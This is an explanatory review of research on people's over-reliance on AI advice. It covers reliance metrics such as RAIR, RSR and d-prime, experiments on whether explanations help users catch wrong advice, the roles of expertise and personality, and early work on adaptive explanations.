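# Tailoring AI explanations to what users know, and reducing over-reliance on AI advice

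## What counts as over-reliance, and what counts as understanding?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. A dermatologist may see a classifier's assessment of a photographed mole before diagnosing it, and a student may ask a chatbot which answer to a logic problem is right. Because these systems make mistakes, designers often attach an explanation to the advice, hoping to help the person judge whether to accept it. The field that builds and tests these explanations is called explainable AI. Its early experiments used classifiers that sorted reviews, images or loan applications; newer ones often use language models, which write their explanations in prose. Two proposals for better explanations have drawn particular interest. One is to fit the explanation to what the user already knows, and the other is to give reasons against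 the advice as well as for it. Whether either works depends on how researchers define over-reliance and understanding.

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether a hotel review was written by a real guest. After a participant answered, a classifier gave its own label as advice and highlighted the words that most influenced that label as an explanation. The participant could then keep or change her answer. If she first judged the review genuine and the classifier labelled it fake, she over-relied on the AI if she switched to "fake" when the review was genuine, and under-relied if she stayed with "genuine" when it was fake.

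These terms describe what people do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes over-reliance from trust, which is a state of mind. A person may follow advice she distrusts because she is short of time. Questionnaires are a weak substitute for watching behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425), leaving about 82% of the variation in their behaviour unexplained.

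### The answer-advice-answer experiment

To find out whether advice changed someone's mind, researchers need to know what the person thought beforehand, so the standard experiment asks for two answers to every question. In the hotel-review study, participants practised on two reviews with feedback and then judged 16 more without it. For each review, they first read the text, answered, and rated their confidence. Then they saw the classifier's label and answered again. One group of 100 saw only the label, and another of 99 (after one exclusion) also saw the highlighted words. Each correct answer earned a small bonus. The classifier was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was wrong on exactly half of them, which gave them enough wrong advice to study.

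Most experiments on appropriate reliance now have participants answer before they see the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 20 of them used this design.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice has a drawback, which Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. Having committed to an answer, people may treat the advice differently than if they had seen it straight away. They may anchor on their own answer and switch too rarely. Designers also use this step deliberately to reduce over-reliance. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which means adding an interface step that makes users think before they accept advice. Measuring reliance this way therefore includes a mild form of an intervention against over-reliance, so the results probably understate how much people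 over-rely when they see the AI's answer first.

### Two definitions, two rates

Researchers define over-reliance in two ways. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) uses a broad definition, under which anyone who follows incorrect advice over-relies. The rate is the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which users end up with the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues use a narrower definition, which counts only cases where the user was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. The rate is the number of such switches divided by the number of cases in which the user started out right and the AI was wrong.

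The broad rate differs from the narrow rate because it also counts cases where the person and the AI independently make the same mistake. Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 reviews. A participant had already made the same mistake on 40 of them before seeing the label, and she keeps those answers. She was right on the other 60 but switches to the wrong label on 30. Her broad rate is 70% (70 of 100), and her narrow rate is 50% (30 of 60). Now suppose a less skilled participant shares the classifier's mistake on 70 of the 100 reviews and switches on 15 of the remaining 30. This participant's narrow rate is also 50%, but the broad rate is 85%, even though both people gave up correct answers at the same rate. A broad rate from a hard task can't sensibly be compared with a narrow rate from an easy one, and even two broad rates are hard to compare unless the users were equally accurate before seeing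 the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues prefer the narrow definition partly on ethical grounds, because it matters whether an AI system misled a competent person or only confirmed an error she would have made alone. An advantage of the broad definition is that it includes mistakes the user and the AI share, all of which the narrow rate leaves out. An explanation that gives reasons against the advice could prompt the user to reconsider such a mistake.

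Researchers have not agreed on what counts as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis place ten of their 22 studies under the broad approach and ten under Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two use a third scheme, which classifies each decision by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. Their appendix adds another variant, which divides the number of switches to wrong answers by the number of all initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right.

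For the narrow approach Schemmer and colleagues supply two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the user started out wrong and the AI was right:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the user switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the user started out right and the AI was wrong:

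$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the user kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. When a question has only two possible answers, the narrow rate of over-reliance is 1 minus RSR, and the matching rate of under-reliance is 1 minus RAIR. The two ratios have to be read together, because a user can score 1 on either without judging the advice, by always switching to the AI's answer (for RAIR) or never switching (for RSR).

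### Telling right advice from wrong

An invented example shows how a fall in over-reliance can mislead. Users answer questions with two options, and in 200 cases their first answer differs from the AI's. The AI is right in 140 of these cases and wrong in 60. With design A, users switch to the AI's answer in 98 of the cases where it is right and 30 of the cases where it is wrong. With design B, they switch in 70 of the cases where it is right and 18 of the cases where it is wrong.

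Over-reliance falls from 50% under design A to 30% under design B, but final answers get worse. Under design A, users end up right 128 times (98 good switches plus 30 cases of resisting wrong advice). Under design B, they end up right 112 times (70 plus 42), because the design prevents 12 bad switches but also loses 28 good ones. A paper that reported only the fall in over-reliance would count design B as a success.

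We need a measure of how well users distinguish right advice from wrong, separate from how readily they accept advice of any kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for problems such as spotting a faint signal in noise, provides one called d-prime. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI advice.

Take the share of right advice that users accept (the hit rate) and the share of wrong advice that they accept (the false-alarm rate). Under design A these are 70% and 50%; under design B, 50% and 30%. Convert each share into a position on the standard bell curve, namely the point with that share of the curve to its left. A share of 50% sits at the centre, at 0. A share of 70% sits at about +0.52, and a share of 30% at about −0.52. Then subtract the position of the false-alarm rate from that of the hit rate:

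$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The difference is 0.52 − 0 = 0.52 for design A and 0 − (−0.52) = 0.52 for design B, so users distinguished right advice from wrong equally well under both designs.

The formula assumes that advice varies in how convincing the user finds it. Right advice is more convincing on average, but the bell curves for right and wrong advice overlap. D-prime is the distance between their centres in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out for the simplest version of the theory. The user accepts any advice that is more convincing than some threshold. The response bias, c, measures where that threshold lies and equals minus half the sum of the two positions. Design B moved the threshold but not the curves, changing c from −0.26 in design A, a lean towards acceptance, to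 +0.26, a lean towards rejection.

The table also includes a design C, which has the effect one would want from an explanation, since users resist as much wrong advice as under design B and still take as much right advice as under design A.

| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 140) | 98 | 70 | 98 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 60) | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| RAIR | 70% | 50% | 70% |
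| RSR | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Over-reliance, narrow definition | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Correct final answers (of 200) | 128 | 112 | 140 |
| Discrimination (d-prime) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.05 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.26 | +0.26 | 0 |

Caution can increase the number of correct answers. If the AI were instead right in 60 of the 200 disagreements and wrong in 140, and the rates of switching stayed the same, design A would yield 112 correct answers and design B 128. Whether users should accept more or less of the AI's advice depends on how good the AI is compared with them. In the original example, where the AI is right in 70% of disagreements, a user who switched every time would get 140 correct answers, well above the totals for both designs.

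Real data have the same structure. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on matters from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they took its advice 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they rejected its advice 80% of the time. People rejected most opposing advice whether it was right or wrong, so the 80% figure alone doesn't show good judgement. The two averages correspond to a d-prime of roughly 0.43, a little below that of designs A and B, with a much stronger lean towards rejection. One of the ten datasets used a hotel-review task much like the one described above, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people were right 51% of the time. Accepting more advice would have helped a great deal in that task. Under-reliance was the more common failure in these experiments, though some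 of it may come from having people answer first.

The hotel-review results of Schemmer and colleagues also look different in this light. Explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The researchers took the high RSR to mean that participants could recognise wrong advice. But participants without explanations switched on 29.6% of the right labels and 28.1% of the wrong ones, so they barely distinguished right advice from wrong. With explanations, the gap widened to 38.9% against 30.6%. The best evidence that this gain is real is the change in accuracy. Seeing only the label lowered participants' accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while seeing the label with highlighted words raised it by 2.5, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.02). The classifier was wrong on half the reviews,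 so a general eagerness to switch could hardly have produced this difference. Explanations seem to have helped participants a little on this one task.

In other studies, explanations shift the threshold for accepting advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed similar examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that pointed to features of the case, and a lower RSR than no explanation. This matches the change from design B to design A. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance overall, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as better discrimination. If enough of the advice is right, a uniform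 rise in acceptance improves the overall score.

*To rely or not to rely?* (2025) reports a shift in the other direction. In its experiment, 400 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, or estimated quantities from images. They then saw advice from a language model, along with one of three interventions meant to improve reliance, and answered again. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Some participants grew more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the advice.

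D-prime can't be calculated directly when a user accepts all the right advice or none of the wrong, because a share of 100% or 0% has no position on the bell curve. Researchers usually fix this by adding half a case to the count of acceptances and one case to the total before dividing. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in a study of whether people can spot AI teammates. Individual scores are also very noisy when each participant sees only a handful of wrong recommendations. All these measures, including the ratios, assume that advice is either right or wrong and that users either accept or reject it. But a language model's answer may be partly right, or may concern a personal choice that has no correct answer, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. Raees and Papangelis list the lack of measures for such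 output as a gap in the field.

### Three kinds of understanding

A user who accepts correct advice after reading an explanation may have learned something from it or may merely have been impressed by it, and her choice looks the same in either case. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that their explanations taught participants something about fake reviews, and they remark that users may be learning from the AI more than judging it. Their experiment could not show this because it did not test learning.

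Such a test can measure whether a participant understands any of three things. The first is the subject matter, here what distinguishes a fake review from a genuine one. The second is the reason for a particular piece of advice, here why the classifier called this review fake. The third is when the AI fails, for instance that it tends to mislabel very short reviews. Understanding one of these doesn't guarantee understanding the others. For example, a participant could explain which words led the classifier to call a review fake without knowing whether those words are signs of a fake review.

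Researchers test people's understanding of the subject matter by having them work without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues propose that participants solve some cases alone before working with the AI and some more alone afterwards, and that learning be measured by the improvement. Practice by itself may raise scores, so the study also needs a comparison group that practises without explanations.

To test whether users understand the reasons for a system's advice, researchers need to ask them about the system. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of how people understand a tool for assessing fairness, distinguishes three question formats. Fact questions test whether users remember specific terms, simulation questions require them to predict what the system will do, and articulation questions require an explanation in their own words. Many studies offer multiple-choice answers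 because they are easy to score. These can overstate understanding, since people may guess or recognise an answer they could not have produced.

The natural test of whether users understand when an AI fails is a simulation question about errors, in which they see new cases and predict which ones the AI will get wrong. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) used a related test. Participants saw three image classifiers that gave identical answers on five images and differed only in their explanations, then had to pick the one that would be most accurate on unseen images. This is a useful test of whether people can use explanations to find the better system, but it doesn't test whether they know where a given system goes wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a user might detect, from random errors, which follow none. No explanation can teach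 users to anticipate random errors, which limits how well anyone can learn to predict an AI's failures.

Measuring discrimination can't replace any of these tests. A user can catch wrong labels either by knowing hotel reviews well or by knowing the classifier's weak spots, even if she knows little or nothing about the other. You can't tell from a high d-prime which kind of knowledge she has, and the difference matters once the AI changes or is no longer available.

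Felt understanding is how well users say they understand. It is easy to measure, but people can feel that they understand and still fail a test. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) measures felt and tested understanding separately. Participants studied a system that makes recommendations to groups, with a text explanation, a graphical explanation, or none. They answered six questions that tested their understanding, and rated two statements about their own understanding both before and after those questions. The analysis used the later ratings, which participants gave after seeing what the questions required.

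Few studies are this thorough. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) finds that user studies with non-experts typically measure task performance, whether people know when to trust the model, or self-reported understanding and trust. It also cites a survey that found results were often inconsistent across studies, mainly because the studies evaluated explanations in different ways. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that, according to earlier reviews, many papers on explanation methods involved no users, and many of the rest relied heavily on ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) screened the full text of 274 papers. They excluded 84 because they contained no user study and another 39 because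 they did not evaluate the explanation. The final review included 82 papers.

The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed are among the more careful ones, because the review included only studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. According to the review, only four of them also measured understanding, each time through users' own ratings. Measuring reliance can show that a new explanation led people to accept wrong advice less often, but not whether they understood anything better.

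## Why do explanations lead people to accept wrong advice, and does expertise protect them?

Most experiments have found that explanations don help users spot wrong advice, even though an explanation of wrong advice should expose the faulty reasoning behind it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work in which explanations left over-reliance unchanged or made it worse. Bansal and colleagues, for example, found that explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

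The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows a similar pattern with a language model. 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars judged whether a seller's asking price was reasonable or too high. They saw GPT-5.1's verdict before giving any answer of their own, and half of them also read a short explanation. The AI was right about 75% of the cars. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could easily be chance (p = 0.52), so participants with explanations still accepted 62% of the AI's mistakes. These rates correspond to a d-prime of 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, but the researchers found no reliable improvement in telling right advice from wrong.

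### What might make an explanation persuasive

One account is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and don't examine the reasons it gives. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with no real content raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones did. They compare this to an older finding that people were more willing to let a stranger use a photocopier if the stranger gave a reason, even an empty one.

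Another part of the used-car experiment supports this account. Some participants saw two further verdicts beside the overall one, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. When these two agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants took the agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had picked the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share the same mistake. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them had almost no effect.

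A second possibility is that people read the explanation and find it convincing because it is well written. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, and deliberately deceptive explanations also exploit people's tendency to trust fluent writing. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite earlier fact-checking studies, including one by Si and colleagues, in which explanations written by a language model led people to wrong conclusions. If fluency persuades people, a polished explanation should work better than an empty one, whereas the two should work about equally well if the presence of any explanation is enough.

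Or people may skip the explanations. Warren and colleagues cite studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on the sources that an AI system linked to. This would account for why explanations often fail to help, but not why they sometimes make people more likely to accept advice, since an explanation that nobody reads should have no effect.

Many researchers attribute over-reliance to cognitive bias. On this view, people over-rely by default because they think quickly and by rule of thumb unless something makes them slow down. Cognitive forcing, which is meant to slow people down, reduced over-reliance in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, as this view would predict, but it also reduced acceptance of right advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose instead that people accept wrong advice when checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. They argue that people don't always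 over-rely. For example, few people would send their boss an automatically suggested reply to an important email without reading it.

### The cost of checking

In this account, which Vasconcelos and colleagues adapt from behavioural economics, a user can either rely on the AI or engage with the task. Engaging means solving the problem alone or verifying the AI's answer, perhaps using its explanation. Each option has drawbacks, such as the time and mental effort it takes, and benefits, such as money or the satisfaction of being right. The user weighs these, perhaps unconsciously, and chooses the option that seems better overall.

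Suppose an AI gets a fifth of its answers wrong, and each right answer earns the user 1 cent. If she checks everything and corrects every mistake, she gains an average of 0.2 cents per question, which is hardly worth a minute of searching. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking gains her 10 cents per question. An explanation can change whether she checks, but only if it makes checking clearly easier.

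Vasconcelos and colleagues think so many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations didn't make the AI's answers easier to check. In a reading-comprehension task, reading the AI's explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage. When people estimate the calories in a photographed meal, an explanation that lists the calories in each ingredient leaves them with several things to estimate instead of one. The researchers then used mazes, because they could control the difficulty and look for conditions in which explanations would help.

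Participants recruited online had to say which of four exits was the true way out of a maze. The researchers simulated the AI and made it right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. The main explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's recommended exit. When the advice was wrong, this path went through a wall. Participants first practised with feedback, alone and then with the AI. They then did either 30 test mazes with six wrong recommendations or 15 of the largest mazes with three, all without feedback. The researchers used the broad definition of over-reliance.

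The table gives the results of the three pre-registered experiments that measured over-reliance. A positive number means people over-relied more in the condition named first. The numbers are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not percentage points, so they show the direction of an effect better than its size. Where the interval includes zero, the experiment found no clear difference.

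| Experiment | Comparison | Maze size | Difference in over-reliance (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (340 people) | No explanation against highlighted path | 10 × 10 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| 1 | No explanation against highlighted path | 25 × 25 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| 1 | No explanation against highlighted path | 50 × 50 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2 (340 people, half of them from experiment 1) | Written directions against highlighted path | 25 × 25 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
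| 2 | Written directions against highlighted path | 50 × 50 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 4 (114 people) | No explanation against highlighted path | 50 × 50 | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |
| 4 | Bonus of 1 cent against bonus of 50 cents | 50 × 50 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

Highlighting made no difference in the smallest mazes, which people could solve at a glance. In the largest mazes, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised the share of mazes people got right. General suspicion of the AI would probably not have raised that share, because the AI was right four times out of five. The researchers had predicted less over-reliance in the mid-sized mazes but did not find a clear reduction.

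The second experiment made the explanation harder to use. Instead of a highlighted path, participants got written directions ("left, up, right") for the same path and had to trace it through the maze themselves. They over-relied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. This is evidence against the idea that people accept advice just because it comes with an explanation. If they did, the written directions should have raised over-reliance above the level seen with no explanation, but the researchers found no sign of that at any maze size.

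A third, exploratory experiment tested whether over-reliance could fall to zero. In one version, the highlighted path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and people who saw this accepted none of the wrong recommendations. However, this group had only 15 people, with three wrong recommendations each. No real system could offer such an explanation, because an AI that could detect that its path had crossed a wall could look for a different path instead. In another version, shown to 16 people, the path stopped at the wall, and this was not clearly better than ordinary highlighting.

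The fourth experiment varied the benefit of checking. Each participant did half of the mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer and the other half for 50 cents. Participants over-relied less when the bonus was larger. The highlighted path again reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes.

The last experiment, with 76 people, measured how much they valued explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's recommendation, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. The first offer with an explanation was 50 credits, and the next fell to 25 if the participant accepted or rose to 75 if she refused. Five such choices showed how many credits she would give up for the explanation. People valued the highlighted path about 17 credits more in mid-sized mazes than in small ones, and about 19 credits more than written directions. In the mid-sized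 mazes, 19 credits were worth roughly 2 cents.

These experiments show that people can use an explanation to catch mistakes, and that whether they do depends partly on effort and reward. It is less clear how far this result extends beyond mazes. A highlighted path contains everything a person needs to check the answer, and anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. Most explanations are harder to check. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* points out that the used-car explanations described how the system reached its verdict but added no new evidence about the car.

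Vasconcelos and colleagues had tried text first. In two earlier pre-registered studies, people answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, and the AI highlighted the text containing its answer. The researchers stopped both studies early because no large effect appeared. They suggest that five paragraphs were not hard enough, since many participants said they had just skimmed for keywords. That may be right, but it points to a weakness in the cost-benefit account, because whenever an explanation fails to reduce over-reliance, one can say afterwards that it didn't make checking easy enough. The researchers explain the result for mid-sized mazes in the same way. Yet in the last experiment people valued the highlighted path more in mid-sized mazes than in small ones, although it had not clearly reduced over-reliance in either. A stricter test would measure how much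 effort an explanation saves and use that to predict how much it reduces over-reliance.

### Showing the evidence

In fact-checking, a more realistic way to make AI advice easier to check is to put the evidence on the screen. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to evaluate an AI system's verdicts on eight claims taken from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw the verdict and a percentage for the AI's certainty, and could click to open the two documents the verdict was based on. One group also read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, for instance because the two documents conflicted. In place of an explanation, a third group read a restatement of the verdict and the percentage.

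In pilot sessions, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true. Participants read the evidence and largely ignored the AI, so in the main experiment the researchers instead asked participants to decide within five minutes whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

Explanations did not significantly change which verdicts participants used (p = 0.16). The table compares their choices with those in the used-car experiment, with d-prime calculated from the average rates.

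| Experiment and group | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, no explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 0.27 |
| Used cars, explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 0.35 |
| Fact-checking, no explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Fact-checking, explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Fact-checking, explanation of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

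People told right advice from wrong much better in the fact-checking experiment than in the used-car experiment. Every group in the fact-checking experiment could open the evidence documents, so it did not test whether they helped. Its participants could also turn down advice by asking for more research, which is easier than giving the opposite answer, as participants in the used-car experiment had to do. Only four of the eight verdicts were wrong, so a different choice of claims might have produced different rates.

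Participants in the experiment checked less when they were given an explanation. Only 55% to 57% of them opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one. This fits the idea that people save effort by letting the explanation replace some of the reading. The reduced checking did no measurable harm here, perhaps because these explanations quoted or summarised specific passages that people could look up, and some participants said they had caught the AI misreading its sources. But the experiment could reliably detect only medium or larger effects. Acceptance of wrong advice was 4 percentage points higher among participants given explanations of the verdict than among those given none, and a real increase of that size could have gone undetected. Warren and colleagues also warn that an explanation which quotes evidence out of context could be very persuasive, and people would find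 the problem harder to catch if the documents were longer.

People can have the evidence at hand and still judge it badly. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess from each document's style how reliable it was. Some gave more credit to documents that contained statistics, although they couldn't tell from the statistics who had written the document.

### Expertise that checks and expertise that reassures

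If over-reliance depends on how much effort it takes to check the advice, people who know the subject should over-rely less. A car dealer can compare a price with others she has seen, while a novice would have to look up other prices. The used-car experiment gives this some support, although it excluded professional dealers. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about car expertise were more likely to reject the AI's wrong verdicts (p = 0.025), but they were no more accurate overall (p = 0.77). The most likely explanation is that they also rejected more of the right verdicts. Since right verdicts were three times as common, a small increase in the rate of rejecting them would cancel the benefit.

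Dikmen and Burns (2022), in *The Effects of Domain Knowledge on Trust in Explainable AI and Task Performance*, found the same pattern when they supplied the knowledge to non-experts. Participants invested in a simulated lending market with help from an AI assistant, and some could consult knowledge that experts had identified as useful. Those who had this knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and trusted it less, but their investments did no better overall.

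Feeling like an expert can have different effects from being one. Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, had people play a decision game with an automated assistant, and measured their skill and how familiar they said they were with this kind of game. People who claimed more familiarity reported more trust in the assistant but followed its advice less. Explanations swayed only those who claimed very little familiarity, yet the researchers also linked explanations to uncritical acceptance among people who claimed more. Confidence in their own judgement changes how readily people accept advice, but it doesn't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

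Professionals have expertise, but they may lack the time to use it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence of the tool's clinical validation. Training doesn't remove bias either. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite surveys that put the rate of diagnostic error in medicine at 10% to 15%, and attribute three quarters of these errors to faults in thinking. When explanations have helped doctors, they have mostly helped the less specialised. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays benefited from explained advice when it was correct. That result doesn't show whether specialists are better at catching wrong advice.

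Knowing about AI, as opposed to knowing the subject, may be a poor defence against wrong advice. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 53 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in plain language, another just announced each move ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numbers without labels. These numbers were Q-values, which a system trained by trial and error uses to score how good each available move is.

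Participants could not tell which number belonged to which move, so the numbers could not help anyone check the robot's choices. Yet the students rated the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves (p = 0.011). The other group showed no clear preference between the robots on intelligence, and had less confidence in the robot with the numbers than in the one that announced its moves. Across all five qualities that participants ranked, the students had about twice the odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher. They had recently taken exams on the technique that produces such numbers, and they seem to have seen the numbers as a sign of sound reasoning.

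This result fits the competence account in people with technical training. However, Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions and did not ask participants to accept or reject advice. The groups also differed in more than their knowledge of AI, since one was made up of students at a single university and the other of online workers. The study shows that technical training can make an uninformative explanation more impressive, but not that it makes people accept more wrong advice.

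Expertise protects a user only if it helps her check the particular claim in front of her. A doctor who can read the scan can easily test a diagnosis against it. One who knows how neural networks work but cannot read the scan has no such test, and the explanation may impress her more because it looks familiar.

### Can a personality test find the people at risk?

Researchers have also looked for a personality trait that predicts over-reliance. The usual candidate is need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who enjoy it should find checking the AI's advice less burdensome, so they might catch more mistakes.

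Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined data from two of their earlier experiments, in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications with an AI's help. Some participants saw which features of the application had influenced the AI's recommendation. Others saw a more general description of how the model decides, such as a rule it follows. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, people low in need for cognition over-relied on it less with explanations about the particular application than with general ones (11% against 28%). People high in need for cognition over-relied on it more with explanations about the particular application (24% against 17%). Cau and Spano conclude that explanations about the particular application help less analytical users resist wrong advice but persuade more analytical users to follow it.

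This finding is based on 133 decisions, fewer than one per participant, and the interaction is only just significant (p = 0.041). The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the statistical model in the same paper. For job applications, the model's coefficients imply over-reliance of about 62% versus 81% for people low in need for cognition, and 80% versus 67% for people high in it. These differences run in the same direction as the reported ones, but the rates are several times higher.

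The earlier experiments had different results. Cau and Spano report that need for cognition had no overall effect on accuracy in the loan experiment. In the job-application experiment, it did not reduce over-reliance, and people high in the trait did no better with more complex explanations. In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the effect of explanations in the largest mazes would depend on need for cognition, but found no evidence that it did. In an exploratory analysis of the mid-sized mazes, explanations made less difference to people high in the trait. This agrees with part of Cau and Spano's result, but earlier work on cognitive forcing suggested that these people benefit more from being made to think.

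In the used-car experiment, two other traits, familiarity with AI and a general tendency to trust automated systems, also didn't predict how often participants judged the price correctly. No trait could have predicted much, because participants barely differed in accuracy beyond what chance would produce. Each person judged 16 cars, and the average accuracy was about 64%. If everyone had been equally good at the task, chance alone would have given the scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, and the actual figure was 11.5. The researchers' model likewise found almost no stable differences in accuracy between people, but large differences between cars. Participants may still have differed in how readily they accepted advice.

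None of these traits predicts over-reliance well enough to justify giving high and low scorers different explanations. Features of the case seem to matter more. Warren and colleagues found that participants used 62.6% of the AI's verdicts when it was fairly certain and 46.5% when it was not. In Cau and Spano's data, when the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds of a correct decision, while the kind of explanation raised them by about half. A designer who still wants to tailor explanations to each user would do better to find out what the user knows about the problem, since that determines what the user can check.

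## How does a system estimate what a user knows and adapt its explanation?

Programmers began fitting explanations to users' knowledge decades before language models. In the early 1980s, Jerold Wallis and Edward Shortliffe worked on medical expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists. They scored rules and concepts for complexity, so that a program could skip steps that were too hard or too obvious for a particular user. Later that decade, Cécile Paris found that encyclopedia entries for adults mostly described an object's parts, while entries for children explained how it worked. Her text generator, TAILOR, described a device's parts to experts and explained how it worked to novices, and could mix the two for people who knew only some of the parts.

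Modern systems do the same job by first building a user model, an estimate of what a particular user knows, and then choosing the content or wording of the explanation to suit it. Researchers call the result an adaptive explanation. Either step can fail on its own. A system may correctly classify a user as a novice but write an explanation they can't understand, or it may write a good beginner's explanation for someone who doesn't need one.

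### Asking, looking up and testing

The easiest way to find out what people know is to ask them. In *I don't know anything about laptops!*, Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026) had people rate their knowledge of laptops from 1 to 7 and treated anyone who answered 5 or more as an expert. They cite earlier research in which such ratings correlated with tested knowledge. But a single rating for the whole subject can't show when a user understands screens but not processors.

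Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, worked with an AI assistant that answers questions about a company's customer-data software. Users gave their job role and experience, and the researchers looked up how much a typical person in that role knows about each area of the product. This gives a separate estimate for each area without a long questionnaire. However, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, two engineers with the same experience get the same profile even if one has never used the feature in question.

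A questionnaire can also measure a user's traits. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' cognitive abilities*, used two standard tests to find students low in need for cognition and conscientiousness, because earlier work suggested that such students ignore explanations that would help them. These tests estimate how a student is likely to behave rather than what the student knows.

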